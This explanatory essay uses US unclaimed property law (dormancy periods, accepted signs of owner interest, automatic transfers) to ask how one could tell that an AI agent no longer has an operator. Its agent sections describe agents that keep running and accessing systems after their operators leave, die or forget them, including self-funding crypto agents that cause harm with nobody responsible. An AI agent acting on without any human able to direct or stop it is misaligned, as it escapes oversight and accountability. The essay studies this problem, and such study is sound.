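# Unclaimed property law's test of owner activity, and whether it could show that an AI agent has no operator

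## Abandoned property and AI agents without an operator

Under US state unclaimed property law, the state takes custody of property whose owner has gone silent. The law covers bank deposits, shares, unpaid wages, insurance payouts and most other things that one party owes to another or keeps for them. To apply it, a bank or broker has to judge from its own records whether an owner is still there. Those records can mislead, because orders an owner gave years earlier can produce transactions every month after the owner has died.

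AI agents, meaning programs built on an AI model that act over many steps with tools, accounts or money, pose the same problem. An agent can keep working every day after the person who set it up has died, changed jobs or forgotten about it, and its output may look no different. State lawmakers have spent more than seventy years distinguishing an owner's acts from automatic activity that would continue without one, so their rules are a reasonable place to look for a test of whether an agent still has an operator.

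One woman's bank account went on paying her bills for about four years without anyone deciding to pay them. Pia Farrenkopf of Pontiac, Michigan, stopped working in 2008 and, Voice of America reported, had set up her account to pay her bills automatically. According to Grunge's *How An Overdraft Lead To The Discovery Of A Mummified Body*, which relies on the Detroit Free Press, she made her last non-automatic withdrawal on 25 February 2009. The account held about $54,000, which covered the bills until March 2013. The bank that held her mortgage then foreclosed. In March 2014, a worker sent by the bank to repair the roof found her body (FOX 17, 2014).

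### Holder, owner and state

The *holder* is the bank, broker, fund or company that owes or keeps the property. The *apparent owner* is the person whom the holder's records name as owner, who may not be the true owner. For example, someone who sells shares privately and tells no one remains the apparent owner, and the holder has no duty to find out who owns them now. The state acts through an official called the *administrator*. The US Supreme Court held in Texas v. New Jersey (1965) that the state of the apparent owner's last known address has the first right to the property. If the holder has no record of that address, the property goes to the state where the holder is incorporated.

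The law presumes that property is abandoned after a set time without a sign of the owner, called the *dormancy period*. Its length varies by state and by kind of property. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of state-appointed lawyers, drafts model statutes that states may adopt, with or without changes. Its latest on this subject, the 2016 *Revised Uniform Unclaimed Property Act* (the 2016 Uniform Act), sets a period of one year for unpaid wages, three for bank deposits, seven for money orders and fifteen for traveler's checks. The owner of a bank deposit can restart the period by writing to the bank or going there to withdraw cash. If the period ends without a sign of the owner, the holder must try to notify the owner. If that fails, the holder must report the property and hand it over to the state.

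This transfer is usually called *escheatment*, a misleading term because a modern state usually takes only custody of the property. In medieval England, land "escheated" to the Crown when a tenant died without an heir, and the Crown could keep it. Under the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Unclaimed Property Act* (1995), the state holds the property "in perpetuity for the owner", who can claim it. Official advice is inconsistent. The *Informed Investor Advisory* from NASAA, the association of state securities regulators, tells investors that the government "takes ownership", which contradicts the uniform acts. The *Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the federal securities regulator, refers to custody but warns that a successful claimant generally gets back only the cash value on the date of transfer. The Uniform Law Commission concedes that when nobody can identify the owner, custody amounts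 in practice to ownership by the state.

### Intention and silence

At common law, the judge-made law behind these statutes, nobody loses property merely by leaving it alone. In *Rowe v. City of Minneapolis* (1892), a dispute over disused school premises, the Minnesota Supreme Court held that abandonment is "a question of intention". The owner must surrender or disclaim the right. The trial court could weigh the empty building as evidence of abandonment, alongside evidence against it, but the appellants were wrong to treat a certain period of disuse as conclusive.

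The US Supreme Court took much the same view in Tyler v. Hennepin County (2023). A Minnesota county had taken Geraldine Tyler's home for unpaid taxes, sold it, and kept more than she owed. The county argued that she had abandoned the home by not paying. The justices found no precedent for treating a failure to pay taxes as enough by itself to prove abandonment, according to Iowa State University Extension's *Seizure of proceeds of tax sale in excess of taxes owed* (2023). They added that a right can lapse when an owner fails to make any use of property "for a lengthy period of time", which is closer to how unclaimed property statutes work.

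Unclaimed property statutes do not require proof of what the owner intended. Abandonment is presumed, and a sign of interest from the owner defeats the presumption. Under the Uniform Law Commission's 1995 text, property is unclaimed if, for the set period, the apparent owner has not communicated with the holder about it in any recorded way and "has not otherwise indicated an interest". For some property, and in some states, the period starts only when mail to the owner is returned.

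The two approaches also differ in what the owner could lose. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes a wallet that a customer leaves in a restaurant. If nobody claims it, the restaurant's owner may come to own it outright, and the law generally requires evidence of an intent to abandon before that happens. An unclaimed property statute accepts weaker evidence, and it can do so because the owner keeps the right to claim the property.

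### Four kinds of absent owner

Because the presumption needs only missing signs, it lumps together owners whose situations have little in common.

Some owners of unclaimed property are dead, and their heirs may not know what they left. The Uniform Law Commission cites the case of an elderly widow, born in Sweden, who died in Florida with no will and no children. Nobody thought to look for relatives in Sweden, so Florida took the proceeds of her house as unclaimed property. A firm that traces owners later found her heirs.

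Other owners are alive and know about the account, but can't be reached because the bank has an old address. Others have forgotten the account. The 1995 drafters dropped an earlier exemption that had protected some deposits if the depositor had other, active property at the same bank, reasoning that a person who knows of one account may not know of them all.

And some owners are content. They bought a fund, meant to leave it alone for twenty years, and are doing so.

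Escheatment can help heirs, people who have moved and people who forgot about their property, because the states run a public search engine for the property they hold. It is a mistake when the owner is content to leave the property where it is. The holder's records can be identical in all of these cases, and even relatives can guess wrong. According to KSL's *Woman whose mummified body found in Pontiac home remembered* (2015), when Farrenkopf was already dead, one of her sisters supposed that she was out of the country or just didn't want to be bothered.

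### The uniform acts since 1954

Some states had unclaimed property laws before 1954, and the laws conflicted. The Uniform Law Commission published its first model act that year, revised it in 1966, and wrote new versions in 1981, 1995 and 2016. By the Commission's count in late 2016, 39 of 53 jurisdictions (the states plus the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands) had some form of the 1981 or 1995 act. California, New York, Texas and Delaware were among the jurisdictions that had their own laws instead.

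Across these versions, the general dormancy period fell from seven years to five in 1981, and then to three in the 2016 Uniform Act. The Commission's comment on the 2016 Act dates the second cut to 1995, but the 1995 text keeps five years for stock, bank deposits and "all other property", and sets three only for certain types, such as retail credits and insurance payouts.

The drafters argued for shorter periods on the grounds that owners get harder to find over time. They wrote in 1995 that the chance of tracing the owner of a paycheck drops materially after one year. A shorter period also brings money to the state sooner. Delaware alone took in over $600 million in 2014, though the Commission insists that revenue should be only a by-product of these laws. But a shorter period also means that more contented owners are presumed to have abandoned their property, because more of them will go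 three years without any sign of activity than will go seven.

The difference could have mattered in Farrenkopf's case if automatic payments did not count as owner activity, a point on which states disagree. A three-year period running from her last withdrawal would have ended in February 2012, when the account still had money in it and a year of bills to come. A five-year period would have ended in February 2014, eleven months after the money ran out.

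### How an AI agent outlives attention

An *operator* is the person or organisation that runs an AI agent and can change or stop it. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of six live agents in February 2026 by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, calls this person the "owner", meaning the human who configures the agent, controls the machine it runs on and can revoke its permissions. The study distinguishes the owner from the provider, the company that supplies the underlying AI model. The distinction matters here because a provider can keep serving a model to an agent long after the operator has gone, without directing the agent.

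An *operator-less agent* is an AI agent that is still running even though nobody who knows about it directs it or would take responsibility for it. This includes a program on a company's servers that no one there knows exists. The company might readily take responsibility for the program if it knew, but until then no one there can direct it or take responsibility for it.

Agents can get into this state through ordinary arrangements, such as schedules that don't depend on anyone reading the results. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied ran around the clock on rented virtual machines, using an open-source framework called OpenClaw. By default, the framework prompts the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention. If nothing does, the agent returns a fixed code, which the framework suppresses, so the operator sees nothing. Operators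 can also schedule jobs for particular times, such as a briefing at seven every morning.

The same study gives some reason to doubt that an unattended agent would get much done. The agents rarely used these mechanisms unless a person told them to, and they tended to ask for detailed instructions even when their operator had told them to act on their own. Scheduled jobs often failed until a software upgrade on 10 February. Left alone, such an agent might repeatedly wake, find nothing on its list and go idle again. But these were early-2026 models on an immature framework. An idle agent that keeps waking is also nearly as misleading as a busy one about whether it still has an operator.

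A payment card on file or a company's cloud account can also keep paying for an agent's computing, as Farrenkopf's account kept paying her bills. Some agents could do without either. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, starts from Spore.fun, an existing system launched in 2024. Its agents have their own cryptocurrency wallets and issue tokens to pay their running costs. When such an agent's wallet is empty, the agent freezes, and it starts again if anyone adds funds, even decades later.

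Finally, an agent's credentials do not lapse when the person who built it leaves. In the typical sequence, according to the vendor Obsidian Security, an employee builds an agent and later leaves the company, which closes the employee's account during its exit procedure but overlooks the agent's. The agent's access tokens stay valid, and it keeps accessing the systems it was set up to use while its alerts go to no one.

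It is unclear how common AI agents without an operator are. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported in 2026 that 82% of enterprises had AI agents in their systems that they had not known about, and that only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. According to The Paypers, the Alliance surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells tools for managing agents' identities, commissioned the work. The 82% is not an estimate of agents without an operator, because an agent unknown to the security team may still have an attentive operator elsewhere in the company. The retirement figure is more informative, because a company without a procedure for switching agents off has to rely on someone remembering them. A separate Alliance survey of 228 professionals, described in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*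 (2026), found that responsibility for agents' access was divided within organisations. Only 15% of those respondents said that their organisation had no agents in production.

### Whose operator has gone

The four kinds of absent owner carry over to agents, with some differences.

Writers on the subject turn first to the case of an operator who has died. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that finds its own funding, pays for its own servers, and causes harm years after its owner's death, when a search for a responsible person finds nobody. The same problem can arise when the operator was a company that has dissolved or an online collective whose members have drifted away. Hu and Fangting point out that no rule on a blockchain distinguishes a wallet whose owner is dead from one whose owner is asleep.

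Some unreachable operators have lost the key that controls their agent. They may know exactly what the agent is doing and be unable to stop it, and the agent has no operator only if they would also refuse to answer for it. The others have only changed email address without telling the hosting company, so their agents still have operators, even if the host thinks otherwise.

Forgetting is probably the most common case inside companies, and it shows that an AI can have an owner but no operator. Fagan imagines an employee who builds an AI on the firm's server and leaves. The AI later creates another one there, and nobody knows where it came from. Fagan would assign the second AI to the firm because it sits on servers that no outsider can reach. That seems right as a matter of property, but the second AI has no operator until somebody at the firm notices it.

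A test of operator activity can give a false positive when the operator is satisfied. Hu and Fangting describe a hypothetical operator who set an agent running in November and receives its surplus every Friday. He gives no instructions because he wants nothing changed. A test that classed his agent as having no operator would make the same mistake as a state that takes a patient investor's fund as abandoned.

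An operator may also abandon an agent on purpose, a case the common law would readily recognise. Fagan expects some people to build untraceable agents to escape tax or liability. Those who secretly keep directing an agent are still its operators, but those who really give up control have abandoned it in the common-law sense, which requires intent.

Fagan would give ownership of an untraceable agent to whoever first gains control of it, which leaves open how to establish that the last operator has gone. Hu and Fangting address that problem in a fictional standard dated 2035. Under the standard, a dead owner's agent goes to an heir. If there is no heir, it goes to a steward the community elects, and failing that it "escheats" to a commons. The scheme depends on a registry of deaths, and in their scenario attackers promptly bribe the people who certify them. Unclaimed property law does not require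 proof of death. The holder looks for signs of the owner and, if none appears for long enough, hands the property over, often without learning what happened to the owner.

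## What the law accepts as a sign of the owner

The 2016 Uniform Act calls a sign of the owner an *indication of interest*, and section 210(b) lists the events that qualify. The Uniform Law Commission's official comment records an argument that nobody should treat property as abandoned while there is any reasonable indication that the owner knows about it. The drafters revised the section to "expand and liberalize" the ways an owner can show interest. They also required every sign to be verifiable, so a holder needs more evidence than a clerk's impression that the customer is still around.

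### The list in section 210(b)

The list begins with a record that the owner sends to the holder, or to the holder's agent, about the property or the account that contains it. The drafters replaced "writing" with "record", which covers email as well as paper. A letter complaining about a fee on the account would count, for example, but not one complaining about the queue at the branch.

A conversation also counts if the holder or its agent makes a record of it at the time and keeps that record. If a clerk takes the owner's call but makes no record of it, the call doesn't count under this item, even if the bank's warning letter had asked the owner to call.

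Cashing a check for a dividend, interest or another distribution also counts as a sign of the owner, as does evidence that the owner received such a payment electronically. The electronic payment is a weaker sign because dividends can land in a bank account for years without anyone noticing. Delaware's version of the list, published by Counsel Stack, includes cashing a check but omits receiving an electronic payment.

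Activity that the owner directs in the account counts, including an instruction to increase, decrease or change what it contains. Accessing the account, or information about it, is also enough. The easiest way for an owner who wants no changes to keep the account from being treated as abandoned is to log in once every couple of years and look at the balance. The act has a similar rule for stored-value cards, under which checking the balance restarts the period.

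Deposits and withdrawals can also be signs of the owner. A deposit that the owner decides to make on a particular day clearly counts. The drafters also included automatic deposits that the owner had authorised earlier, but states disagree about whether those count.

Paying an insurance premium is also a sign of the owner. However, some life insurance policies contain an *automatic premium loan* provision, under which the insurer covers missed premiums by lending against the policy's cash value. This can keep the policy in force until the cash value runs out, and the records would show premiums arriving for a policyholder who may be dead. Under the uniform text, these loans do not stop the policy from maturing if the insured person dies before the cash value is used up. Delaware and Tennessee go further by stating that applying such a provision is not an indication of interest. Tennessee's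 rule is in the Tennessee Code's *Indication of apparent owner's interest in property* (2019).

The list ends with a catch-all for any other action that "reasonably demonstrates to the holder that the apparent owner knows that the property exists". This is the closest the drafters came to stating a general test, and it requires the owner only to know about the property, not to want anything or give any instruction. A shareholder's vote could qualify. Computershare, which keeps shareholder registers for companies, includes voting a proxy among the valid contacts in *Escheatment and Unclaimed Property* (2018), although section 210(b) does not mention it.

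States have edited the catch-all. In Utah, which enacted the Uniform Law Commission's act in 2017, the action must show that the owner knows "that the account exists". A person could know that without knowing about a forgotten balance in the account. Delaware has no catch-all. Its list begins with "includes", so a court might accept other signs, but a cautious holder would probably stick to the ones listed. Delaware also added a sign of its own for securities whose owner's last known address is abroad. It accepts a signed Form W-8BEN dated within three years, which is the tax form foreign owners use to certify that they are foreign.

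A California law on cryptocurrency accounts, signed in October 2025, has one of the newest lists of accepted signs. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 822* (2025), the owner can show interest by conducting a transaction, accessing the account electronically, or taking any other action that shows knowledge of the property. The last, a catch-all, is worded almost exactly as in the 2016 Uniform Act.

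### Iowa's requirement of intention

Under a rule in the Iowa Legislature's *Definitions*, last amended in February 2025, an indication of interest is an action showing both that the owner is aware of the property and that the owner "intends for the property not to be presumed abandoned".

Hardly anyone would meet the second half if it were taken literally. A customer who checks a balance wants to know the balance, and has probably never heard of the presumption of abandonment. Iowa's examples, none of which requires the owner to mention abandonment, suggest that the state infers the intention from the act. They include a withdrawal the owner initiates, a balance inquiry, and any conversation that the holder can document and that shows the owner knows about the property.

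The requirement could still matter for an owner who knows about the property and doesn't want it. Suppose a man inherits a bank account, and the bank puts it in his name. He writes to say that he has received the bank's letters, wants nothing to do with the money and will not write again. His letter is a record concerning the account, so under the uniform text it restarts the period. In Iowa it should not, because it shows that he knows about the account but has the opposite of the required intention. Iowa's answer is more sensible here and closer to the common law's test of intention. Few people write such letters about money, but an operator who has finished with an AI agent might well write one to a hosting company.

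In Iowa, an electronic balance inquiry counts only if the owner has "contemporaneously authenticated" their identity, meaning they proved it at the time of the inquiry. A change of address counts only if it is specific to the account. The rule excludes recurring bank transfers, automated postings, unreturned mail, and anything else that the owner did not initiate or that needs no direct response from them. It also excludes computer system conversions. When a bank moves its accounts to new software, every account can end up with a new date that someone skimming the records later could mistake for owner activity.

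### An act, by the owner, that shows knowledge

Apart from Iowa's intention requirement, the two definitions share three elements. The owner must do something, the holder must be able to observe it, and it must show that the owner knows about the property. Each element excludes cases that the other two would allow.

An investor might open every annual statement from her fund company, check the figures against her own records and file the statement away. None of this reaches the company, so it does not count as an act by the owner. If her state counts the period from her last contact, she can lose custody of the fund even though she follows it closely. Hu and Fangting's satisfied operator is in much the same position.

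Two states make exceptions that help people like her. In Vermont, a mailed bank statement that the postal service does not return counts as a sign of the owner for bank deposits, according to Vermont Statutes Online's *Indication of apparent owner interest in property*. For accounts that reinvest dividends or pay them out electronically, Delaware similarly lets the holder rely on an annual tax form, the 1099, that it mailed and did not get back. Neither rule requires the owner to do anything. But mail to a dead owner often doesn't come back either, because a relative or the next tenant keeps it.

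The second element is who acted. Suppose a woman's former husband phones her bank, recites the account number and the date of the last deposit, and asks for the balance. The call shows that he knows details of the account, but if he has no authority to act for her, it is no evidence that she remembers the account or is even alive.

Fund companies try to exclude such calls with security checks. Capital Group, which runs the American Funds, says in its *Inactive Account FAQs* that it accepts a conversation with a representative if the caller has passed a security verification. It also accepts a call to its automated system if the caller supplies an account number, Social Security number or fund identifying number. Computershare counts calls and website visits only when it can validate that they came from the shareholder or a legal representative. A check based on numbers can't prove that the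 caller is the owner, because someone else, such as a former husband, may know all of them.

Some statutes count activity without specifying who must have caused it. A section of the New York Abandoned Property Law, *Unclaimed property held or owing by banking organizations*, exempts a deposit from the presumption of abandonment if the amount has gone up or down within three years, other than through interest or dividends. In states that adopt the 2016 Uniform Act's optional section on gift cards, the five-year period runs from the card's purchase or its most recent use, whoever used it. Disregarding who acted makes sense for gift cards, which people buy to give away, but it is harder to defend for bank deposits, because a stranger's payment into the account would prevent the presumption.

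The third element is knowledge. Suppose a woman tells her bank that she has moved and asks it to send her mortgage statements to the new address. The bank also has a savings account that her grandmother opened in her name decades ago and never mentioned. The woman owns the savings account and has acted, but her act does not show that she knows the account exists. If the bank's software copies her new address to both accounts, the savings account will appear to have had a recent update from its owner. Iowa addresses this mistake by requiring that an address change be specific to the account.

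The 2016 Act also guards against wrongly assuming that an owner knows about the property. Under section 210(d), the owner's contact with anyone other than the holder or the holder's representative counts as a sign of the owner only if a record of the contact shows that the owner knew of a right to the property. Firms that trace owners for a fee call people who have never heard of the money. Such a firm could talk with an owner at length, and log the call carefully, without telling her what the property is or who has it.

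### Contact about a different account

Several states relax the knowledge element when an owner has more than one account with the same holder. Under the broadest rule, section 1136(g) of Delaware's statute, an indication of interest in one investment or account counts for all the owner's accounts with that holder. In Delaware, if the woman who wrote about her mortgage also had a checking account at the bank and wrote about that, her savings account might not be treated as unclaimed, even though she didn't know about it.

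The 1995 uniform act rejected this kind of inference when it dropped the old exemption for depositors with other, active property at the same bank. That was right as a matter of evidence, but the policy question also depends on what happens to the property next. If the bank is already in touch with the owner about one account, it can tell her about the other, and sending the money to a state official seems a roundabout way to return it to her.

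Tennessee's rule takes some account of both points. Both properties must be of a kind the statute covers, with the same name and address on file. As the code is laid out, a written communication from the owner about the other property is then enough. Any other sign of the owner on that property counts only if the holder also writes to her about the inactive account, at the address it regularly uses for the active one. The letter gives her a fair chance of learning about the forgotten account, whereas Delaware's rule applies whether or not anyone tells her. Vermont counts activity in another account with the same business without requiring a letter. California's cryptocurrency law counts any activity involving other property with the same holder, so a customer who trades actively on an exchange would also preserve a forgotten second account there.

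In practice, fund companies group accounts by tax number. Capital Group treats contact about one account as contact about every American Funds account under the same Social Security or taxpayer number. If a related account has a different number, as a child's account might, the owner or an authorised representative must contact the company about it separately. Allspring, another fund company, gives shareholders the same advice about accounts under one number in its *Notification of Account Inactivity*.

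Neither company limits this advice to states that have a linked-account rule, and the 2016 Uniform Act has none. The catch-all in section 210(b) could justify the practice in some cases. A shareholder who logs in and sees all her accounts on one screen has reasonably demonstrated that she knows about all of them, but one who phones about a single account has not, unless the representative mentions the others and makes a note of it.

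### Proving that the owner made contact

Owners have reason to be most careful about relying on telephone calls. Allspring tells its shareholders that a call with a security check keeps an account active, except for residents of New York, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Vermont, for whom "telephone calls do not qualify as activity". Those residents can instead log in, buy or redeem shares, cash a check or write a letter.

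Allspring's advice for Tennessee and Vermont is stricter than the statutes. Both states accept an oral communication if the holder makes a record at the time and keeps it, and the 2026 edition of the Tennessee Code still includes that rule. Allspring does not explain the difference. Its advice may reflect older law, since Tennessee last amended its section in 2017 and Vermont's took effect in January 2021. Or it may prefer not to rely on its call records in those states.

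A holder has some incentive to demand stronger signs of the owner than the law requires. The Uniform Law Commission says that a holder who delivers property to the state is indemnified against any resulting loss. A holder who wrongly keeps the property has no such protection, and Computershare describes audits by states and their contractors that can last several years. In a formal dispute, the 2016 Act puts the burden on the administrator to prove that the property is presumed abandoned. But the holder decides first, usually long before that, and an owner who relied on a phone call may not know that the holder disregarded it.

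New York's position rests more clearly on its statute. A deposit there is not presumed abandoned if the bank has on file "written evidence", received within three years, that the owner knew of it. The owner can also preserve a passbook account by presenting the passbook for the bank to enter interest. For securities that a bank holds for someone else, the tests are whether the owner has claimed any of the payments due and whether the bank has received a written communication about the security. A bank's own note of a telephone call may not meet the second test, because the owner has sent nothing in writing. In *Importance of Owner Contact in Unclaimed Property* (2021), Joseph and Narez of the compliance firm Sovos warn that New York may not accept telephone contact for every type of property. They recommend recording the date and time of any call, and say that most if not all states prefer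 written correspondence as evidence.

Many state laws predate the methods that owners now use to contact holders. Computershare found in 2018 that statutes often did not address telephone, email or web contact, though state auditors accepted these in practice. Newer laws generally let the owner choose the method and require the holder to keep a record. In California, a holder of cryptocurrency who hears from an owner by telephone or electronically must document the contact in a memorandum and keep it on file. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2335 (Valencia)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, confirms that oral and electronic communications stop the dormancy period if a memorandum or other record of them exists.

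Verifiability therefore covers two facts: that the contact took place and that it came from the owner. A dated note of a call is good evidence that the call took place but may be poor evidence of who called. Similarly, a login record shows when someone used the right password but not who entered it. None of the laws described here requires certainty about who made the contact. Iowa comes closest by requiring authentication at the time, but a thief with the password would still pass.

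### When the presumption arises

The holder can work out the date of the presumption once it has decided which signs to accept. For most property under the 2016 Uniform Act, the calculation is:

*presumption date* = the later of (*trigger date*, *last accepted sign*) + *dormancy period*

The trigger date is the date the period starts, and it depends on the kind of property. For unpaid wages, it is the day they become payable. For a certificate of deposit, it is the day the certificate matures. If the certificate renews automatically, the period starts on the first maturity date unless the owner consented to the renewal in a record at about that time. For shares and other securities, the period starts when a second consecutive letter to the owner comes back undelivered, or when the first comes back if the holder waited more than 30 days before sending the second.

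For example, a Utah resident with a brokerage account moves, and a letter from her broker comes back undelivered on 10 March 2022. The broker sends another on 21 March, which comes back on 4 April 2022, and that date becomes the trigger date. On 20 September 2023 she logs in and checks her balance but doesn't update her address. The three-year period runs from the login because it came after the trigger date, so the law presumes the account abandoned on 20 September 2026.

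If she had never logged in, the date would have been 4 April 2025. Utah holders file reports before 1 November each year, covering the 12 months before 1 July. The login therefore moves the account from the report due before 1 November 2025 to the one due before 1 November 2027. The report must also give the date the period began, so the broker has to decide whether the login counted.

A sign from the owner before the trigger makes no difference. If she had last logged in during September 2021, the later date would still be 4 April 2022. She can still undo the presumption by giving a sign after it has arisen. If she logged in for the first time in June 2025, two months too late, the formula would give a new date in June 2028.

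The formula is a reading of section 210(a), whose actual wording is circular. Under that wording, the period after which property is presumed abandoned runs from the later of "the date the property is presumed abandoned" and the owner's latest indication of interest. If the section were applied literally to the Utah account, the returned mail would produce a presumption of abandonment on 4 April 2025. That is later than the 2023 login, so another three years would run from it, ending on 4 April 2028. That would then be the date on which the property is presumed abandoned, and the count would start again, so no property would ever reach the state.

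The drafters cannot have meant that, and their comment on section 201 suggests a more sensible reading. Most of the act's rules on when property is presumed abandoned are "subject to Section 210". According to the comment, this phrase means that certain acts by the owner rebut the presumption that the conditions in those rules, such as returned mail, would otherwise create. It does not add a further standard of owner activity to those conditions. On that reading, the first date in section 210(a) has to be the trigger date, when the count begins.

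Utah and Vermont copied the circular sentence. Delaware and Tennessee replaced it with a simpler one, under which property is not presumed abandoned if the owner indicates an interest in it during the applicable period. That version doesn't state when the next period begins, so a holder has to infer that each sign of interest starts a new one.

Utah also changed the trigger for bank deposits, so the three years run from the earlier of the deposit's maturity and the owner's last sign. The earlier of those dates can never fall after the last sign, so when a holder puts it into the formula, the period always runs from the last sign and the maturity date has no effect. Read literally, the law could presume a five-year certificate of deposit abandoned three years after the owner opened it, two years before it matures.

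The length of the dormancy period matters less to an owner who makes contact regularly. Computershare counted 33 jurisdictions with a three-year period for shareholders' property in 2018, 18 with five years and one with seven, and a shareholder who logs in every January is safe in all of them. Each accepted sign of the owner restarts the period, so a monthly event that counted as a sign would keep the property from ever being presumed abandoned, even if the owner had died.

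## Recurring and automatic transactions

A *standing instruction* is an order that an owner gives once and that produces repeated transactions, such as a monthly transfer into savings. States differ on whether these transactions count as signs of the owner. California, Wisconsin and the 2016 Uniform Act all count a transfer that the owner authorised earlier. Iowa does not, and several other states have statutes that could support either answer. Many people believe that these transactions never count. Allspring, for example, tells shareholders that automatic transactions do not qualify as account activity "per state laws", which is wrong as a general statement about the states.

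FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, says in its guide *Avoiding and Recovering Unclaimed Investment Assets* that some states do not count automatic deposits or withdrawals as owner activity. It advises investors to ask their firm how it interprets the law and treats automatic contributions. Interest credited automatically generally does not count as owner activity.

Allspring's answer may still be right for many of its own accounts. The Uniform Act's rule on automatic transfers covers accounts "at a financial organization", a term that fits a bank or credit union better than a mutual fund. A monthly purchase of fund shares might have to qualify under a different item, as activity the owner directed.

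### States that count automatic transfers

Section 210(b)(5) of the 2016 Uniform Act counts deposits and withdrawals as owner activity, including "an automatic deposit or withdrawal previously authorized by the apparent owner". The only exception is the automatic reinvestment of dividends or interest. The Act sets no limit on the age of the authorisation. If an owner set up a monthly transfer between accounts at two banks in 2005 and has not thought about it since, each transfer still counts as a withdrawal from one account and a deposit into the other. Even if the owner died, neither bank would presume its account abandoned while the transfers continued.

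California changed its law in the same year. Its statute already protected a bank account if the owner had "increased or decreased" the balance within three years, but that wording leaves open whether an automatic transfer counts as the owner's act. The State Controller, whose office takes custody of unclaimed property there, did not count recurring electronic transfers as "live contact". *Unclaimed Property* (2016), a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of the bill, reports the Controller's complaint that each year thousands of people with active accounts received needless letters warning that the state would take their money, and that the state took it if they did not respond.

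The new rule, which Law360 (2016) quotes, makes banks treat certain electronic transactions as if the owner had made them. These include single or recurring debits and credits that the owner authorised, as well as payroll deposits and deductions. Deposits of federal benefits such as social security count even if "a responsible party" authorised them, so the owner may have done nothing. According to the California Assembly (2016), a late amendment postponed the change by a year, to 1 January 2018.

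The committee knew of no opposition, and the Assembly had passed an earlier version by 78 votes to 0. The Controller's support is good evidence that the letters were a nuisance, because the office was supporting a change that would reduce the property it received. But the committee's analysis does not estimate how many of these accounts belonged to people who had died. Their heirs would have had a reason to object, but those who didn't know about the accounts couldn't have done so.

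Like the Uniform Act, the Wisconsin Legislature's *2021 Wisconsin Act 87* (2021) counts deposits and withdrawals that the owner authorised earlier and excludes automatic reinvestment. It goes further by also counting the owner's use of another account at the same bank, or payments on a loan there, if the bank has the same mailing address for both. The rule's wording came from the Wisconsin Legislature's *Senate Amendment 1, to Assembly Bill 325* (2021), which Senator Petrowski offered on 1 October, and the bill became law on 5 November.

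Because of another item in the Wisconsin list, the treatment of transfers hardly matters for banks there. Any written correspondence from the bank to the owner, such as a statement, is a sign of the owner's interest if the postal service does not return it and the bank keeps a record of returned mail. A bank that posts one statement a year to a working address therefore has a new sign of interest every year, even if no money moves. Wisconsin's dormancy period for deposits is five years, so the postal service would have to return the bank's mail for years before the deposit was presumed abandoned.

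### States that exclude them or leave the question open

Iowa moved in the opposite direction. The definition that the Iowa Legislature (2016) published in January of that year did not exclude recurring transfers. Iowa has amended the rule twice since then, in December 2016 and February 2025, and the version that the Iowa Legislature (2026) published this February does exclude them. The rules also define the "last activity date" as the last verifiable date on which the owner initiated activity or made contact. A bank in Iowa therefore can't simply take the date of the latest transaction from its software.

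New Jersey draws a similar distinction, but for a different purpose. Under a 2009 version of the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Unclaimed Personal Property*, dormancy depends on a lack of customer-initiated activity, deposits or withdrawals, passbook updates and "non-repetitive transfers". A single transfer keeps an account active, but a monthly one apparently does not. Interest postings, automatic interest transfers and service fees have no effect either. "Non-repetitive" applies only to transfers, so a customer whose wages arrive by direct deposit could argue that each payment counts as a deposit.

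The New Jersey definition comes from the rules on dormancy fees, which limit when a holder may charge customers for leaving property inactive. It does not determine when the state may take the property. It is still a useful example of regulators trying to separate a customer's acts from what they call "system generated activity", and of how hard that is to do in one sentence.

Other statutes don't mention automatic transfers. Arizona's list of signs of owner activity, as Counsel Stack publishes it, includes "making a deposit to or withdrawal from a bank account". Delaware's list doesn't mention deposits or withdrawals, so a transfer there would have to qualify as "activity directed by an owner". Whether an automatic transfer after a customer's death meets either test depends on how one interprets the instruction she left. New York exempts deposits whose amount has changed other than through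 interest or dividends, and that wording seems to include changes made by automatic transfers.

### One account under both rules

Suppose a woman deposits $500 in her savings account on 10 March 2021. On the same day, she sets up an automatic transfer of $100 into it on the tenth of every month from her account at another bank. She never contacts the savings bank again, and the dormancy period is three years.

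Under a rule like Iowa's, her last act was on 10 March 2021, so the law presumes the account abandoned on 10 March 2024. By then 36 transfers have added $3,600 to the account, but they don't change that date. Under the Uniform Act's rule, the transfer on 10 April 2021 moves the date to 10 April 2024, and the next one moves it to 10 May 2024. Each transfer restarts the three-year period, so the law doesn't presume the account abandoned while the transfers continue.

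Suppose that she died in May 2021, and that her other account ran out of money after the transfer on 10 June 2025. Under the Uniform Act's rule, the presumption would arise on 10 June 2028, just over seven years after her death. Under Iowa's rule, it would still arise in March 2024. But if she is alive and saving for a new roof, Iowa's rule presumes that she has abandoned an account she adds money to every month.

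The Uniform Act's rule does more harm when the standing instruction takes money out. Pia Farrenkopf's automatic payments continued until her account was empty. If a state counted those payments as activity by her, the account would not be presumed abandoned until there was nothing left to keep for her heirs.

### One act or a decision every month

There are two competing readings of a standing instruction. On the *single-act reading*, the owner acted once, when she gave the instruction, and the bank has been carrying it out since. On the *renewed-decision reading*, she decides again every month by leaving the instruction in place.

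Allspring applies the single-act reading to its own customers. It lists setting up a new automatic payment plan as one way to keep an account active, but the payments that follow do not count.

The best argument for the single-act reading is about evidence. An event shows that the owner is present only to the extent that it is more likely when she is present than when she is gone:

*odds after the event* = *odds before* × (*chance of the event if the owner is present* ÷ *chance of the event if the owner is gone*)

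A login is much stronger evidence than a recurring transfer that an account's owner is present, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose the odds are 19 to 1 that the owner of a certain kind of account is present. Within three years, 60 in 100 accounts with present owners show a login, compared with only 1 in 100 accounts with absent owners, where someone else used the password. A login multiplies the odds by 60, to 1,140 to 1. Suppose also that a monthly transfer is still running after three years for 85 in 100 present owners and 70 in 100 absent ones. The transfer raises the odds only to about 23 to 1.

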